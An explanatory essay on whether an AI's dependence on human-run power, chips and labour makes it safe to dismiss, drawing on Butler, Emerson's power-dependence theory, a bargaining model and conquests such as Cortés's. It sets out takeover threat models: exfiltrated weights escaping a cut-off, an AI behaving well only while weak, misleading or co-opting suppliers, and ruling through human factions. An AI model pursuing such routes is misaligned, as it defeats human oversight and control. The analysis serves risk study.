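# Does Depending on Humans for Power and Hardware Make a Superintelligent AI Safe to Dismiss?

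## The argument from dependence and what an AI system needs to run

A superintelligent AI would be a computer system that outperforms people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Some researchers fear that such a system could pursue aims its makers never intended and that people could not stop it. One of the most common replies is that the system, however clever, would need people to provide electricity, computer chips and repairs. On this view, people could switch it off if it misbehaved, and a system clever enough to be dangerous would presumably foresee this and avoid harming its suppliers.

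The argument from dependence holds that people can safely dismiss a more capable agent because it needs resources that a weaker party supplies. For AI, the suppliers are the people who run power plants, data centres, chip factories and mines. The argument is right that every AI system now in operation would eventually stop without human labour. People who worry about AI generally accept this, but they doubt that much follows from it.

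### The argument step by step

In conversation, people usually make the argument in a sentence or two. The blog post *Thoughts on AI "escaping the box"* (2024), which disputes the argument, gives a version its writer often hears: an AI that killed everyone would have no source of energy, because "We're the ones running the power plants." The full argument has five premises, some far more secure than others.

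1. An AI system needs resources that people supply.
2. People could withhold those resources.
3. People would notice the danger in time and choose to withhold them.
4. The AI could not make people go on supplying it.
5. The AI could not replace its human suppliers first.

So the AI cannot do serious harm, and people may safely dismiss it.

The premises call for different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is a matter of engineering. Premise 2 is about whether people have the means to carry out a cut-off, which is the deliberate withholding of electricity, hardware or network access from an AI system. That depends on who can reach the switches and whether the switches cover every machine the system runs on. Premise 3 depends on how closely people watch AI systems and what they would lose by stopping one. Premise 4 would fail if an AI could threaten, pay, deceive or persuade enough suppliers, or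 if it were so useful that they preferred to keep it going. Premise 5 would fail if self-sufficient AI arrived. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses that term for AI systems and machines that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died.

People have leverage over an AI if they can change what it does by threatening to withhold something it needs. In one version of the argument from dependence, the threat alone is enough to control the AI, so nobody has to shut it off. This version needs the same premises, that people would notice the danger and act while the AI still needed them. An AI that expected people to miss the danger, or expected to have replaced them by the time they acted, would have no reason to comply.

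The argument needs all five premises to hold, so it is less certain than any one of them. If someone grants premise 1 and gives each of the other four a 90% chance of holding, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The other 34% is the chance that dependence fails to give the promised protection, in which case safety would have to come from somewhere else, such as the AI's own aims. This is not the same as the chance of a disaster, since an AI that had escaped its suppliers' control might still be harmless.

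The words "in time" in premise 3 also matter a good deal, because cutting off an AI does not undo what it has already done. An AI could depend on people throughout and still help someone release a pathogen an hour before they switched it off.

### Three conclusions of different strength

Dependence can support at least three conclusions, and a speaker who defends the weakest may leave an audience believing the strongest.

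- Constraint: an AI has to take account of the people who supply it.
- Exclusion: some outcomes cannot happen for now, because they would destroy what the AI runs on.
- Dismissal: concern about serious harm from AI is needless.

The first two premises are nearly enough to show that an AI would be constrained, and hardly anyone disputes that conclusion. But it doesn't establish how the AI would respond. It might behave well, hide what it was doing, or work to loosen the constraint.

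To rule out an outcome in which every human dies tomorrow and the AI carries on for centuries, the argument needs only premise 1 and the present-tense version of premise 5. It does not need the premises about human vigilance and resolve, because power plants without staff would stop even if nobody noticed anything or threw a switch.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, argues that an AI with long-term aims would be risking its own future if it killed people before testing that it could run its entire supply chain. It adds that people could spot such tests much more easily than a lie about the AI's intentions. AI Impacts still does not call AI safe. It accepts that an AI might win over the people with the necessary skills, though it expects this to be hard, and that an AI without long-term aims might destroy itself along with everyone else.

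To justify dismissing the danger from a superintelligent AI, the argument needs all five premises to hold for every kind of serious harm and for as long as anyone relies on them. Dismissing a danger means no longer spending effort on it. A true statement about what an AI could not do this year does not justify that, because it does not cover next year or harms that leave the power plants running.

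Dismissing the risk also makes premise 3 less likely to hold. People notice a danger in time because somebody is looking for it, and they can cut off an AI because somebody has kept the means in working order. If everyone stopped worrying, fewer people would do either. A defender can answer that data centres have circuit breakers anyway, and that operators monitor their machines for commercial reasons. That seems right for visible malfunctions. It is less reassuring about a system that performs well for its customers while also doing something else, since commercial monitoring would give nobody a reason to stop it.

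### Butler's machines

The argument is much older than the computer. In 1872 the English writer Samuel Butler published *Erewhon*, a satirical novel about a country whose people had destroyed most of their machinery. Three of its chapters, beginning with *The Book of the Machines*, present the treatise that persuaded them to do so. Its fictional author is alarmed by how fast machines are changing compared with animals and plants, not by any machine that already exists, and he wants people to restrain them while they still can.

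In the following chapter, *The Machines*, he states the argument from dependence as an objection to his own view. The objection is that machines will always work for our advantage and remain our inferiors for ever, because they owe their existence to their power of "ministering to human wants" and die out when they stop being useful. He replies that people also depend on machines. He reckons that if people lost every tool, every garment and all their mechanical knowledge, the race would be extinct in six weeks, so they cannot let all machines die out. He adds that stokers, colliers and coal merchants spend their working lives feeding engines, and asks whether more people may already be tending machines than tending other people.

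In the best-known passage, he responds to some acquaintances who hold that machines can never become a form of life because they have no reproductive system and people must make them. He answers that red clover cannot reproduce unless the humble bee (the bumblebee) fertilises it, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. He counts the bee as part of the clover's reproductive system and asks why people should not be part of the machines'.

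Butler's comparison with clover shows that something can spread and develop while it relies on a completely different kind of helper. It shows less about which side has more power, because people, unlike bees, can find out how machines depend on them and might well agree to stop helping. The comparison therefore counters the inference from premise 1 alone to weakness, but it does not refute premises 2 and 3.

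The treatise addresses those premises in the concluding chapter of *The Machines*, using the example of an engine driver. He can stop his train whenever he likes, but he chooses to stop only where others have told him to or when something blocks the line, because he gets his food and warmth from employers who want the train to run. Hardly any driver has ever stopped an engine on a whim. His reasons for using his power to stop the train therefore come from other people. The chapter also considers the harm a general cut-off would do. Steam had allowed the population to grow, so withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the number of people with no extra food for them.

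Butler also describes the comfort that someone who believes the dependence argument might take from it. His author complains that many people expect the machines to treat them kindly, as a farmer treats useful animals, because the machines' existence will depend largely on theirs. On this view, the machines will rule with a rod of iron but will not eat anyone. The author recoils because this consolation accepts every fact about dependence and still leaves people in servitude. It rules out people being eaten, but that is not enough to make the machines safe to dismiss.

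*Erewhon* is satire, and its treatise describes changes over tens of thousands of years, so it is not evidence about what AI systems will do. But it contains most of the arguments that people still make about machines' dependence on humans.

### Turing's off switch

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, cited Butler's *Erewhon* in a talk from about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should expect them to take control in the way the book describes.

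Turing's remark about the power supply comes from a different talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. It aired on the Third Programme, a highbrow evening radio service whose broadcasts drew audiences of around 90,000 in 1949 (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). Turing told his listeners that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they ought to feel greatly humbled as a species.

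Turing grants the switch only for the sake of argument, in a sentence about human pride. He does not ask whether it would work, and says that people would be humbled either way. Neither side can cite the remark as his view on whether people could keep control, although his other talk suggests that he did not expect them to keep it for ever.

The computers of the time needed constant human attention. EDSAC, the Cambridge machine, contained 3,000 valves (glass tubes that did the work of today's transistors), and in its early days, according to Jones, it typically ran for only minutes between failures. An operator in 1951 needed only to walk across a room to cut off a computer. There were also very few of them. EDSAC's designer, Maurice Wilkes, told listeners in the same series that the electronic computers in operation could be counted on the fingers of one hand.

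### A present-day believer

A sincere modern statement of the argument is *The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. It describes AI systems and humans as living in symbiosis, and argues that only a suicidal AI would exterminate people, because the electricity would stop without them. It also claims that humans can exist perfectly well without AIs, which Butler's treatise denies. It concludes that superhuman AIs would see this imbalance of power and, since they would probably be rational, would find it in their interest to cooperate.

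Other members of the forum pressed the writer on how long this could last. One pointed out that AI systems may not always need what supports them now, and that people might survive under an AI's control as slaves or livestock, which would also be a catastrophe. Another accepted the exclusion but not the dismissal, in the terms used above, granting that the post had a valid case against near-total extinction in the short to medium term but none against wider disasters.

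In replies, the writer concedes that premise 5 will not hold permanently. The writer thinks robotics will advance far more slowly than software, but that AIs will eventually stop needing humans, much as a child becomes independent of its parents. The writer even agrees that if superhuman AIs wanted to kill people, people would die. Once AIs no longer need humans, the writer's reassurance relies on the hope that empathy grows along with intelligence, which may be sound but is separate from the argument from dependence.

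One of the writer's complaints is valid. People who think a superhuman AI can't be turned off will never build fail-safes, and so will make their own prediction come true. People who think nobody will ever need a fail-safe won't build one either.

### What an AI system runs on

An AI model is physically a very large file of numbers called weights. The file does nothing until chips read the numbers and calculate with them. Compute is the processing power developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once.

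A typical server holds about eight GPUs, and racks of servers fill a data centre. The building is designed mainly to supply uninterrupted electricity and remove heat. Chips turn nearly all the power they use into heat, which is carried away by fans, chilled water or liquid coolant. Fast cables join the chips so that thousands of them can work on one model, and other network links connect the building to its users. Technicians replace the chips, cables, pumps and power supplies that fail.

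A large AI site draws hundreds of megawatts, and the biggest in operation approach a gigawatt, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. AI Impacts points out that this power comes through the grid from plants that people run, and that other people make the many replacement parts needed when things break.

Chips also need replacing. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. This range is rough, because owners often retire chips when newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so a system that couldn't get new chips might use its old ones for longer. Some chips also fail long before the average. At a steady rate of replacement, a fleet of 35,000 chips with an average life of six years would need about 16 new chips a day.

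The replacements come from fabs, the factories that make computer chips. A few companies dominate each stage. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips. It prints their finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor comes from South Korea. All of these companies depend on makers of ultra-pure gases and chemicals, and on the mines and refineries that yield silicon, copper and rarer materials.

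AI Impacts particularly stresses the workers' knowledge, much of which is tacit, meaning practical know-how that nobody has written down. Engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI that had read every published document on chip-making would still lack some of the knowledge needed to run a fab.

Premise 1 is therefore much stronger for some resources than for others. Electricity has many sources, including diesel generators and solar panels, while advanced chips have very few and are the hardest resource to replace. But an AI could go without new chips for years, whereas the chips it runs on need power at every moment.

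### Training a model and running a copy

The existence of gigawatt sites doesn't show that an advanced AI could run only in one, because training a model is different from running it. Developers train a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights. Running the model means using the finished weights to do work.

Engineers have a rule of thumb for the arithmetic. It counts data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data. Running takes about two operations per weight for each token that the model reads or writes. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training data:

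- training takes 6 × N × D operations in total;
- running takes 2 × N operations per token.

Dividing the computation for training by the computation for running the model on one token gives 3 × D, so training a model takes as much computation as running it on three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters (N) on 100 trillion tokens (D) takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, finishing in 100 days takes about 35,000 chips, which draw about 50 megawatts including cooling. The finished weights, at one byte each, take up 200 gigabytes, so they fit on a portable drive or in the memory of a single eight-chip server. That server draws about 10 kilowatts, close to what a home charger for an electric car uses. At one server per copy, the training hardware could run more than 4,000 copies of the model,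 and each server can handle many tasks at once.

Some real models have several times as many weights as the one in this sketch and need several servers per copy. Developers also spend heavily on further training, in which a model learns by trial and error. Even so, making a model takes far more hardware than running one copy.

This affects premise 2 by changing what a cut-off has to cover. The people who run a large site can shut it down, and a site that size would be hard to hide. But if a copy of the weights has left the site, suppliers have to find every server that could run it, among the very many that companies own or rent out around the world. A developer who has just finished training also has enough idle hardware to run thousands of copies, so the number of AI workers can jump without anyone building or buying anything.

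A few copies on stray servers can do far less work than thousands in a data centre. They also could not train a successor of their own size in any useful time, since a single server would need more than a thousand years on the figures above. Cutting off the large sites might not end such a system, but it could still help the defender by leaving only a few slow copies, dependent on chips that nobody was replacing.

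## When being needed gives a supplier power

A few slow copies of the AI on stray servers would still need electricity and spare parts from somebody. That need might not let people influence what the copies did, because the power suppliers get from being needed ranges from a great deal to none.

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson set out a general theory of when being needed gives someone power. It is about as favourable to the argument from dependence as a theory could be.

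### Emerson's equations

Emerson objected to the habit of treating power as something a person or group has. Calling someone powerful means little unless we know whom they have power over, since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. He therefore describes power as a feature of a relationship and defines it using two quantities.

- Dependence: one party depends on another more the more it wants something the other can provide, and less the more easily it could get the same thing elsewhere. The cost of switching counts against the alternatives.
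- Power: one party's power over another is the amount of resistance it could overcome, or roughly how far it could push the other into doing something it would rather not do.

He then sets the two equal. If P(A over B) is A's power over B, and D(B on A) is B's dependence on A:

- P(A over B) = D(B on A)
- P(B over A) = D(A on B)

Both equations hold at once, so each side usually has some power. A's advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A, or P(A over B) − P(B over A). If the difference is zero, neither side dominates, but both can still have a lot of power. Two people who badly need each other, for example, can control each other much more than two casual friends can.

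Nobody can put real numbers into these equations. Emerson says only whether wants and alternatives each raise or lower dependence, and leaves it to experiments to find out exactly how they combine.

Now let A be the people who supply an AI and B the AI. Almost any goal the AI might have would require it to keep running, so it would have a strong reason to want electricity and working chips. At present it has no other source of either, so on Emerson's account these people have great power over it. Emerson's equations do not include the AI's intelligence. He deliberately leaves out personal traits and skills because the ones that matter in one relationship may be useless in the next.

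The theory assumes that the dependent party wants something. If an AI cared only about finishing its present task, people would have little to threaten it with. They could still switch it off, but the prospect of being switched off after it finished would not change what it did now.

### How the dependent side catches up

Emerson thought lopsided relationships were unstable because the stronger party tends to use its advantage, and its demands push the weaker party to change something. Sometimes the weaker party changes only its attitude, so that giving in hurts less. Emerson calls this cost reduction, and it leaves the weaker party just as exposed to the next demand. The balance shifts only when one party's dependence on the other changes. Dependence has two ingredients for each of the two parties, so Emerson arrives at four ways to change it.

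He illustrates them with children. Two children, A and B, are each other's only playmate, and they take turns at deciding what to play. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now needs B less, while B needs A as much as before. Emerson expects A to get its way more and more often, even if none of the children understands why. The balance could return in any of these ways:

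- Withdrawal: B loses interest in playing with other children.
- New sources: B makes friends with C, or with somebody else.
- Giving status: B makes the friendship more valuable to A, for instance by showing admiration. Emerson notes that prestige is well suited to this, because many people value it highly and it costs little to give.
- Coalition: B and C deal with A as a single party, so that A can no longer turn to one when the other refuses. Emerson's large-scale example is the organisation of workers into a labour movement.

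An AI that depended on people could use a version of each. It could withdraw by learning to do the same work with less hardware. It could gain new sources by finding suppliers in other countries or designing machines to do the suppliers' jobs. It could become so useful or such pleasant company that people would hate to lose it. And if many AI systems acted together, people could not get rid of a troublesome one by switching to another.

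Much of this could happen without any AI intending it. Developers already want their systems to be efficient, reliably supplied and popular, because such systems make more money. As with the children, the balance could shift without anyone understanding that it was shifting.

Emerson's theory therefore supports the argument from dependence at a given moment, but it also predicts that the dependence will come under pressure. It does not predict how quickly this will happen. Nor does it predict which of the four changes will occur, which Emerson says depends on the particular case. People can also use the same methods to protect their position, by organising their own coalition of suppliers and keeping alternatives to any one AI.

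The evidence behind the theory is modest. Emerson briefly reports two experiments in which members of a group conformed more when they cared about the group and less when other groups accepted them. Those results fit his account of dependence, but they concern people in groups, so applying it to an AI is an extrapolation.

### From need to leverage

Emerson treats power as a potential that becomes visible when one party demands something the other would rather refuse. He left the question of when people notice and use their power to later research. His theory suggests that a supplier must meet four conditions before being needed gives it leverage.

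- It knows that it is needed, and can tell the other side what it wants.
- It can act as one, if it consists of many separate people or firms.
- It can bear the cost of stopping.
- It can stop before the other side finds a substitute.

Suppliers that have no leverage individually can have a great deal when they act together. Suppose ten power companies sell equal amounts of electricity to a data centre that can run on the output of nine. If one company refuses to sell, the data centre can still run. If two refuse, it gets a ninth less than it needs, and if all ten refuse, it shuts down.

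A supplier of something vital may have very little leverage if others can easily supply it too. Emerson asks, for example, whether baseball teams value a pitcher above a centre fielder because the pitcher matters more to the game or because good pitchers are harder to find, and he thinks scarcity is decisive.

People depend heavily on wheat, cattle and bees but don't negotiate with any of them, which shows that a supplier can be badly needed and still have no leverage. If all the world's wheat died, famine would follow. Losing every cow would ruin many farmers, and losing every bee would damage harvests of fruit and nuts.

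Being needed gives wheat no power, because wheat knows nothing and can't make demands. A cow can refuse to move, but it can't organise the herd, and a farmer can replace it. Bees come closer to having leverage, because they can sting a beekeeper or abandon the hive. But they can't offer to stay in return for better treatment, and beekeepers can reduce stinging with smoke. Smoke makes bees fill up on honey, as they would before fleeing a fire, and full bees are less likely to sting.

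Farmers do take care of these suppliers. They water wheat, feed cattle and protect bees from disease because they want the supply to continue. So needing a supplier does constrain whoever needs it. But farmers decide what care to give, and they slaughter individual cattle while keeping the herd going.

When someone suggests that an advanced AI might trade with people, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing people want, or nothing people couldn't simply take. The researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks this explanation is broadly wrong. If ants could do useful work for people, something else would have to be preventing trade, and an obvious candidate is that nobody can explain a job to an ant or agree on a price with it.

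Unlike wheat or bees, the crew of a power plant knows what it supplies and can threaten to withhold it, explain the threat, and withdraw the threat once the other side complies. The comparison with wheat and bees shows that being needed is not enough to give a supplier power, but it does not show that people would lack leverage over an AI.

The remaining conditions are harder for people to meet, partly because the suppliers who could most easily act together are not the ones whose refusal would take effect fastest. The few makers of advanced chips might conceivably agree to stop selling, but an AI could look for a substitute while its existing chips lasted. A general cut-off of electricity would work at once, but it would need the cooperation of very many people. The operator of a data centre can act alone and immediately, but only against the machines in that building. Whether people could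 endure the effects of stopping supply depends on how much they have come to rely on the AI.

### A bargaining example

A simple model can show how these costs affect each side's share. It uses a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for dividing something that two parties can have only if they agree. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for real AI systems.

Suppose an AI and the people who supply it have 100 to share. If they fail to agree, the relationship ends and each side is left with its outside option, which is 50 minus any harm the break does to it. Nash's rule picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. Because the total is fixed, this means splitting the gains equally.

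If the AI would lose 40 from a break and people would lose nothing, the AI's outside option is 10 and people's is 50. Those add up to 60, so the two sides gain 40 in total by agreeing, and each takes 20. The AI ends up with 10 + 20 = 30 and people with 50 + 20 = 70. The same method gives the other rows.

| Who a break would hurt | AI's outside option | People's outside option | Joint gain from agreeing | AI gets | People get |
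|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI, by 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Each side, by 40 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Only people, by 40 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 |

In general, the AI's share is 50 plus half the difference between what people would lose from a break and what the AI would lose. Its share is 30 when only the AI would suffer from a break, but 50 when people have come to need it just as much, even though the AI would lose the same amount in both cases.

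An AI could even get 70 without becoming any less dependent on people. If it would lose 40 from a break and people would lose 80, the formula gives 50 + (80 − 40)/2 = 70. People's outside option would then be −30, so a break would leave them worse off than getting nothing. Something like this could happen to a hospital that had dismissed everyone who knew how to run it without the AI. The AI can therefore need people as much as before, while they lose the bargaining strength that this need was supposed to give them.

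Two kinds of change can turn a relationship with a 70–30 split in people's favour into the reverse. People lose more from a break as they reorganise their work around the AI, scrap the older systems and let their own skills lapse. The AI loses less as it gains backup power, spare chips, copies in other places and suppliers who will deal with it when others won't, and it would lose far less if robots could do the suppliers' work. Businesses have ordinary reasons to make most of these changes. People could slow them by keeping staff in practice and maintaining systems that work without AI, and could use AI systems from several developers so that losing one mattered less.

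An AI that expected its position to improve would have a reason to accept 30 for now and cause no trouble. Its good behaviour while people held the advantage would then be weak evidence of how it would behave later. People, whose position would weaken over time, should settle the terms early, but those terms are only useful if something still enforces them after the balance has shifted.

The model treats "people" as a single bargainer, but an AI might deal with each supplier separately, like the data centre with ten power companies. It also assumes that both sides know what each would lose in a break, keep their promises and cannot take what they want by force or deceit. An AI that could mislead its suppliers might never need to bargain with them. People might also get more than 70 if they could switch the AI off and get the same work from an obedient one.

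### Intelligence and power

Neither the bargaining formula nor Emerson's equations include how clever either side is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also separate power from intelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that power, not intelligence, is what matters when judging AI's effects. Modern people differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not do.

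Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which people could lose control of AI. Increasing capability would give AI systems more power, and that power would let them escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think that people who worry about superintelligence have largely given up on preventing capable systems from gaining power, and so rely on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from becoming powerful through familiar engineering measures, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

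Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that many of the limits on AI's power do and should lie outside the systems themselves, so that an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Reliance on human-run power plants and fabs looks like a limit of this kind, so the two essays partly support the argument from dependence. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling AI without aligning it is not especially hard, but they want people to build and maintain the controls rather than dismiss the danger. They also expect a constant temptation to let AI systems carry out larger tasks from start to finish, which would reduce human control. They think the risks will discourage firms from going too far. That may hold for failures that cost a firm money, but a gradual loss of bargaining strength would not show up in any one firm's accounts.

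In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) defends the distinction between the two with examples from politics and history. National leaders are powerful because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them, while physicists, despite their intelligence, do not run the world. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, though Britain built an empire partly because it had so many people like him. Patel still thinks AI could become powerful, because he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way, which would not require a single AI to outwit the world.

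Intelligence, however, is a means of gaining power. A cleverer party could make better use of each of Emerson's four ways of reducing a disadvantage. It could invent a more efficient design, find a supplier that others had overlooked, work out what people would hate to lose, or hold a coalition together. An equation that relates power to dependence at one moment can be correct without including intelligence, even if intelligence largely determines how that dependence changes afterwards.

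One reader replied to Patel that scientific ability and political skill usually belong to different people, who then have to cooperate. Thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI, the reader argued, might combine both and share the same aims, so they would not need to win one another's trust as people do.

In the paper *Control Inversion*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technology, makes a related argument. He argues that a tool gives power to its user, but that AI will increasingly absorb power as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous (described by Jack Clark in *Import AI 435*, 2025). This is a prediction, though the bargaining example suggests one way it could come true. When people hand a task to an AI and stop doing it themselves, they benefit from the work but also make it harder to break with the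 AI.

History gives some reason to doubt that intelligence quickly turns into power. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding argues that people did not come to dominate other species through individual brainpower alone. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics and science as people do now, but their descendants needed thousands of years of accumulated language, culture and technology to use it. Vinding infers that a sudden improvement in one machine's "brain" would not by itself produce a comparable leap in power. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because developers train AI models on much of what people have written. An AI therefore starts with a large part of the culture that early humans lacked, and would not have to repeat the thousands of years it took to build.

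The AI would still lack the physical equipment, which is a better reason to think that its dependence on humans keeps them safe. Even a brilliant plan for a chip factory does not make the concrete set any faster, and workers still have to install the machines and learn to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on bottlenecks of this sort when they argue that AI systems improving their own design would not lead to superintelligence. They admit in a note to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if such self-improvement is achieved. Slow construction also would not protect people from an AI that became indispensable to its suppliers, or found one who would keep it running when the others refused, because neither requires building anything.

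## Rulers, conquerors and parasites that depended on those they dominated

Many conquerors have found people willing to supply them even when others refused. Some relied on their neighbours for food, money and soldiers and still went on to conquer them, so needing a weaker party's resources does not, as a general rule, make someone safe to dismiss. It is much harder to establish how often such conquests happen, because people write more books about conquerors who succeeded than about those who starved.

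### The East India Company

The East India Company began as a London trading firm and ended up ruling most of the Indian subcontinent, largely with Indian soldiers, Indian taxes and loans from Indian bankers. *Measuring Colonial Extraction* (Nogues-Marco, 2021) puts the Company's territory in 1765 at 378,000 square kilometres, with 30 million inhabitants. By 1859, just after the British Crown took over, Britain directly ruled 2.5 million square kilometres and 145 million people.

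In Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj*, the historian William Dalrymple attributes the East India Company's conquest of India mainly to money. European drill and firearms gave the trading companies an early advantage. In 1746, for example, 700 French-trained Indian soldiers beat off more than 10,000 Mughal cavalry. But Indian states had begun to catch up by the mid-1760s, and they inflicted heavy defeats on the Company in 1779 and 1780. The Company still had far more cash than they did. Late in the century, Bengal gave it a surplus of 25 million rupees a year, while Mahadji Scindia, one of its main rivals, struggled to net 1.2 million from his lands in Malwa.

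The Company had won Bengal with the help of the Jagat Seths, a banking family that controlled the province's mint and the transfer of its taxes. Siraj ud-Daula, the new nawab (ruler), demanded 30 million rupees from the head of the family and struck him when he said it was impossible. The bankers then planned a coup and raised the money to bring in the Company's commander, Robert Clive. Clive defeated the nawab at Plassey in 1757, and eight years later the Company took control of Bengal's finances.

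The Jagat Seths had just used their leverage to bring down a ruler, so they presumably knew how much the Company needed them. But Bengal's taxes gave the Company security it could offer any lender. In 1782 it announced that another house would replace the Jagat Seths as the government's banker, and bankers from across India later competed to supply its army with cash. The Company still needed bankers as much as before, but it could do without the Jagat Seths. Emerson's theory predicts that a supplier will lose power in this way when the side that depends on it finds other sources.

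The Company could also use what one group supplied to get another to cooperate. Nogues-Marco calculates that land taxes provided more than three-quarters of its Indian revenue in 1787–88, and its charters of 1793 and 1813 required it to pay the army and navy before anything else except the costs of collection. Farmers' taxes therefore paid the soldiers who made it dangerous for farmers to stop paying. In the early nineteenth century the Company's army grew to 195,000 men, about twice the size of the British army.

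A wider refusal to cooperate might have stopped the East India Company. According to the Lowy Institute's *Original corporate raiders*, a review of Dalrymple's book on the Company, Hyderabad, the Marathas and Mysore would have defeated it completely if they had kept their alliance together. In 1857, a century after Plassey, a large part of the Company's Bengal army rebelled. Britain suppressed the rebellion with reinforcements from overseas and Indian troops who had stayed loyal. The rebellion ended the Company's rule, but the Crown took over the government and Britain ruled until 1947.

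### Cortés and his allies

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he had overthrown the Aztec empire, which had several million people. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the conquest in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that a small force can take over a region without starting out stronger than everyone else in it.

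The Spaniards were at their weakest in the summer of 1520. They had been ruling the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, through its captive emperor, until the inhabitants besieged them and they fought their way out with heavy losses. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans could have killed them or let them go hungry. One commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to side with the Aztecs, but other leaders overruled him, and Tlaxcala gave the Spaniards food, shelter and troops.

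By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors in the final assault of 1521, making up roughly 1% of the army or less. The Tlaxcalans kept supplying them because they saw the Aztecs as the greater enemy, and so few foreigners can hardly have seemed likely to take over the country. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. Tlaxcala came under Spanish rule too, though it kept some privileges that other towns lacked.

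Kokotajlo's other two conquerors also relied on local help. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor, and then governed through allies and a puppet ruler. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk by Kokotajlo, describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next one. He suggests that an AI could rise in a similar way by advising one human faction against another, until it had become the real ruler and the people who obeyed it were putting down those who didn't.

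Some readers objected that the conquerors won mainly because of disease, not cunning. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that Afonso succeeded without it. He says he is not a historian, but he later read several histories and did not change his mind. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), gives weight to disease, divisions among local peoples and steel weapons together. If the conquerors could have won only amid such upheaval, their success is a precedent for what an AI might do in a crisis, but a poor guide to what it could do in calmer times.

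### Hosts that feed their parasites

Some parasites control the animals they depend on more completely than any conqueror has controlled his subjects. Amazon ants have sickle-shaped jaws suited to fighting, but the workers can't feed themselves or raise the colony's young. They raid the nests of other ants and carry off pupae, which look after the colony once they emerge as adults. These captives could starve the colony by stopping work, but they have grown up with its smell and treat it as their own.

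A young cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest survives by a similar deception. It pushes the warblers' eggs out of the nest and then makes a begging call that sounds like a whole brood of chicks. The warblers bring it about as much food as they would bring several chicks of their own.

Cowbirds can also harm hosts that reject their eggs. In an experiment published in 2007, the biologists Jeffrey Hoover and Scott Robinson studied brown-headed cowbirds, which lay eggs in the nests of prothonotary warblers. When the researchers removed the cowbird's egg and left the nest open to cowbirds, raiders attacked 56% of the nests, compared with 6% when the researchers left the egg in place. Raiders attacked none of the nests that cowbirds couldn't reach, so the cowbirds were almost certainly responsible. The open nests without a cowbird egg also produced 60% fewer young warblers than the nests that still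 had one, so warblers in this position would raise more young by feeding the intruder than by getting rid of it.

These parasites are weaker evidence about AI than the human conquests, because natural selection shaped their methods over a vast number of generations and their hosts can't explain a trick to one another. Even so, many hosts have evolved defences, such as throwing out eggs that look wrong. Biology also doesn't support a rule that the cleverer animal wins. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that lions and leopards quite often kill the chimpanzees that share their habitat.

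### The theory of withdrawn obedience

In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that subjects can bring down a tyrant without attacking him, because they supply his power. A tyrant is one man, and the only extra eyes and hands he has are those his subjects lend him. La Boétie wrote that if they stop supporting him, he will fall like a huge statue that has lost its base.

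La Boétie also tried to explain why this happens so rarely. People who grow up under a tyrant get used to obeying. The tyrant also shares the proceeds with five or six favourites, who have 600 people profiting under them, who in turn have 6,000 under them. Many people therefore have something to lose if he falls.

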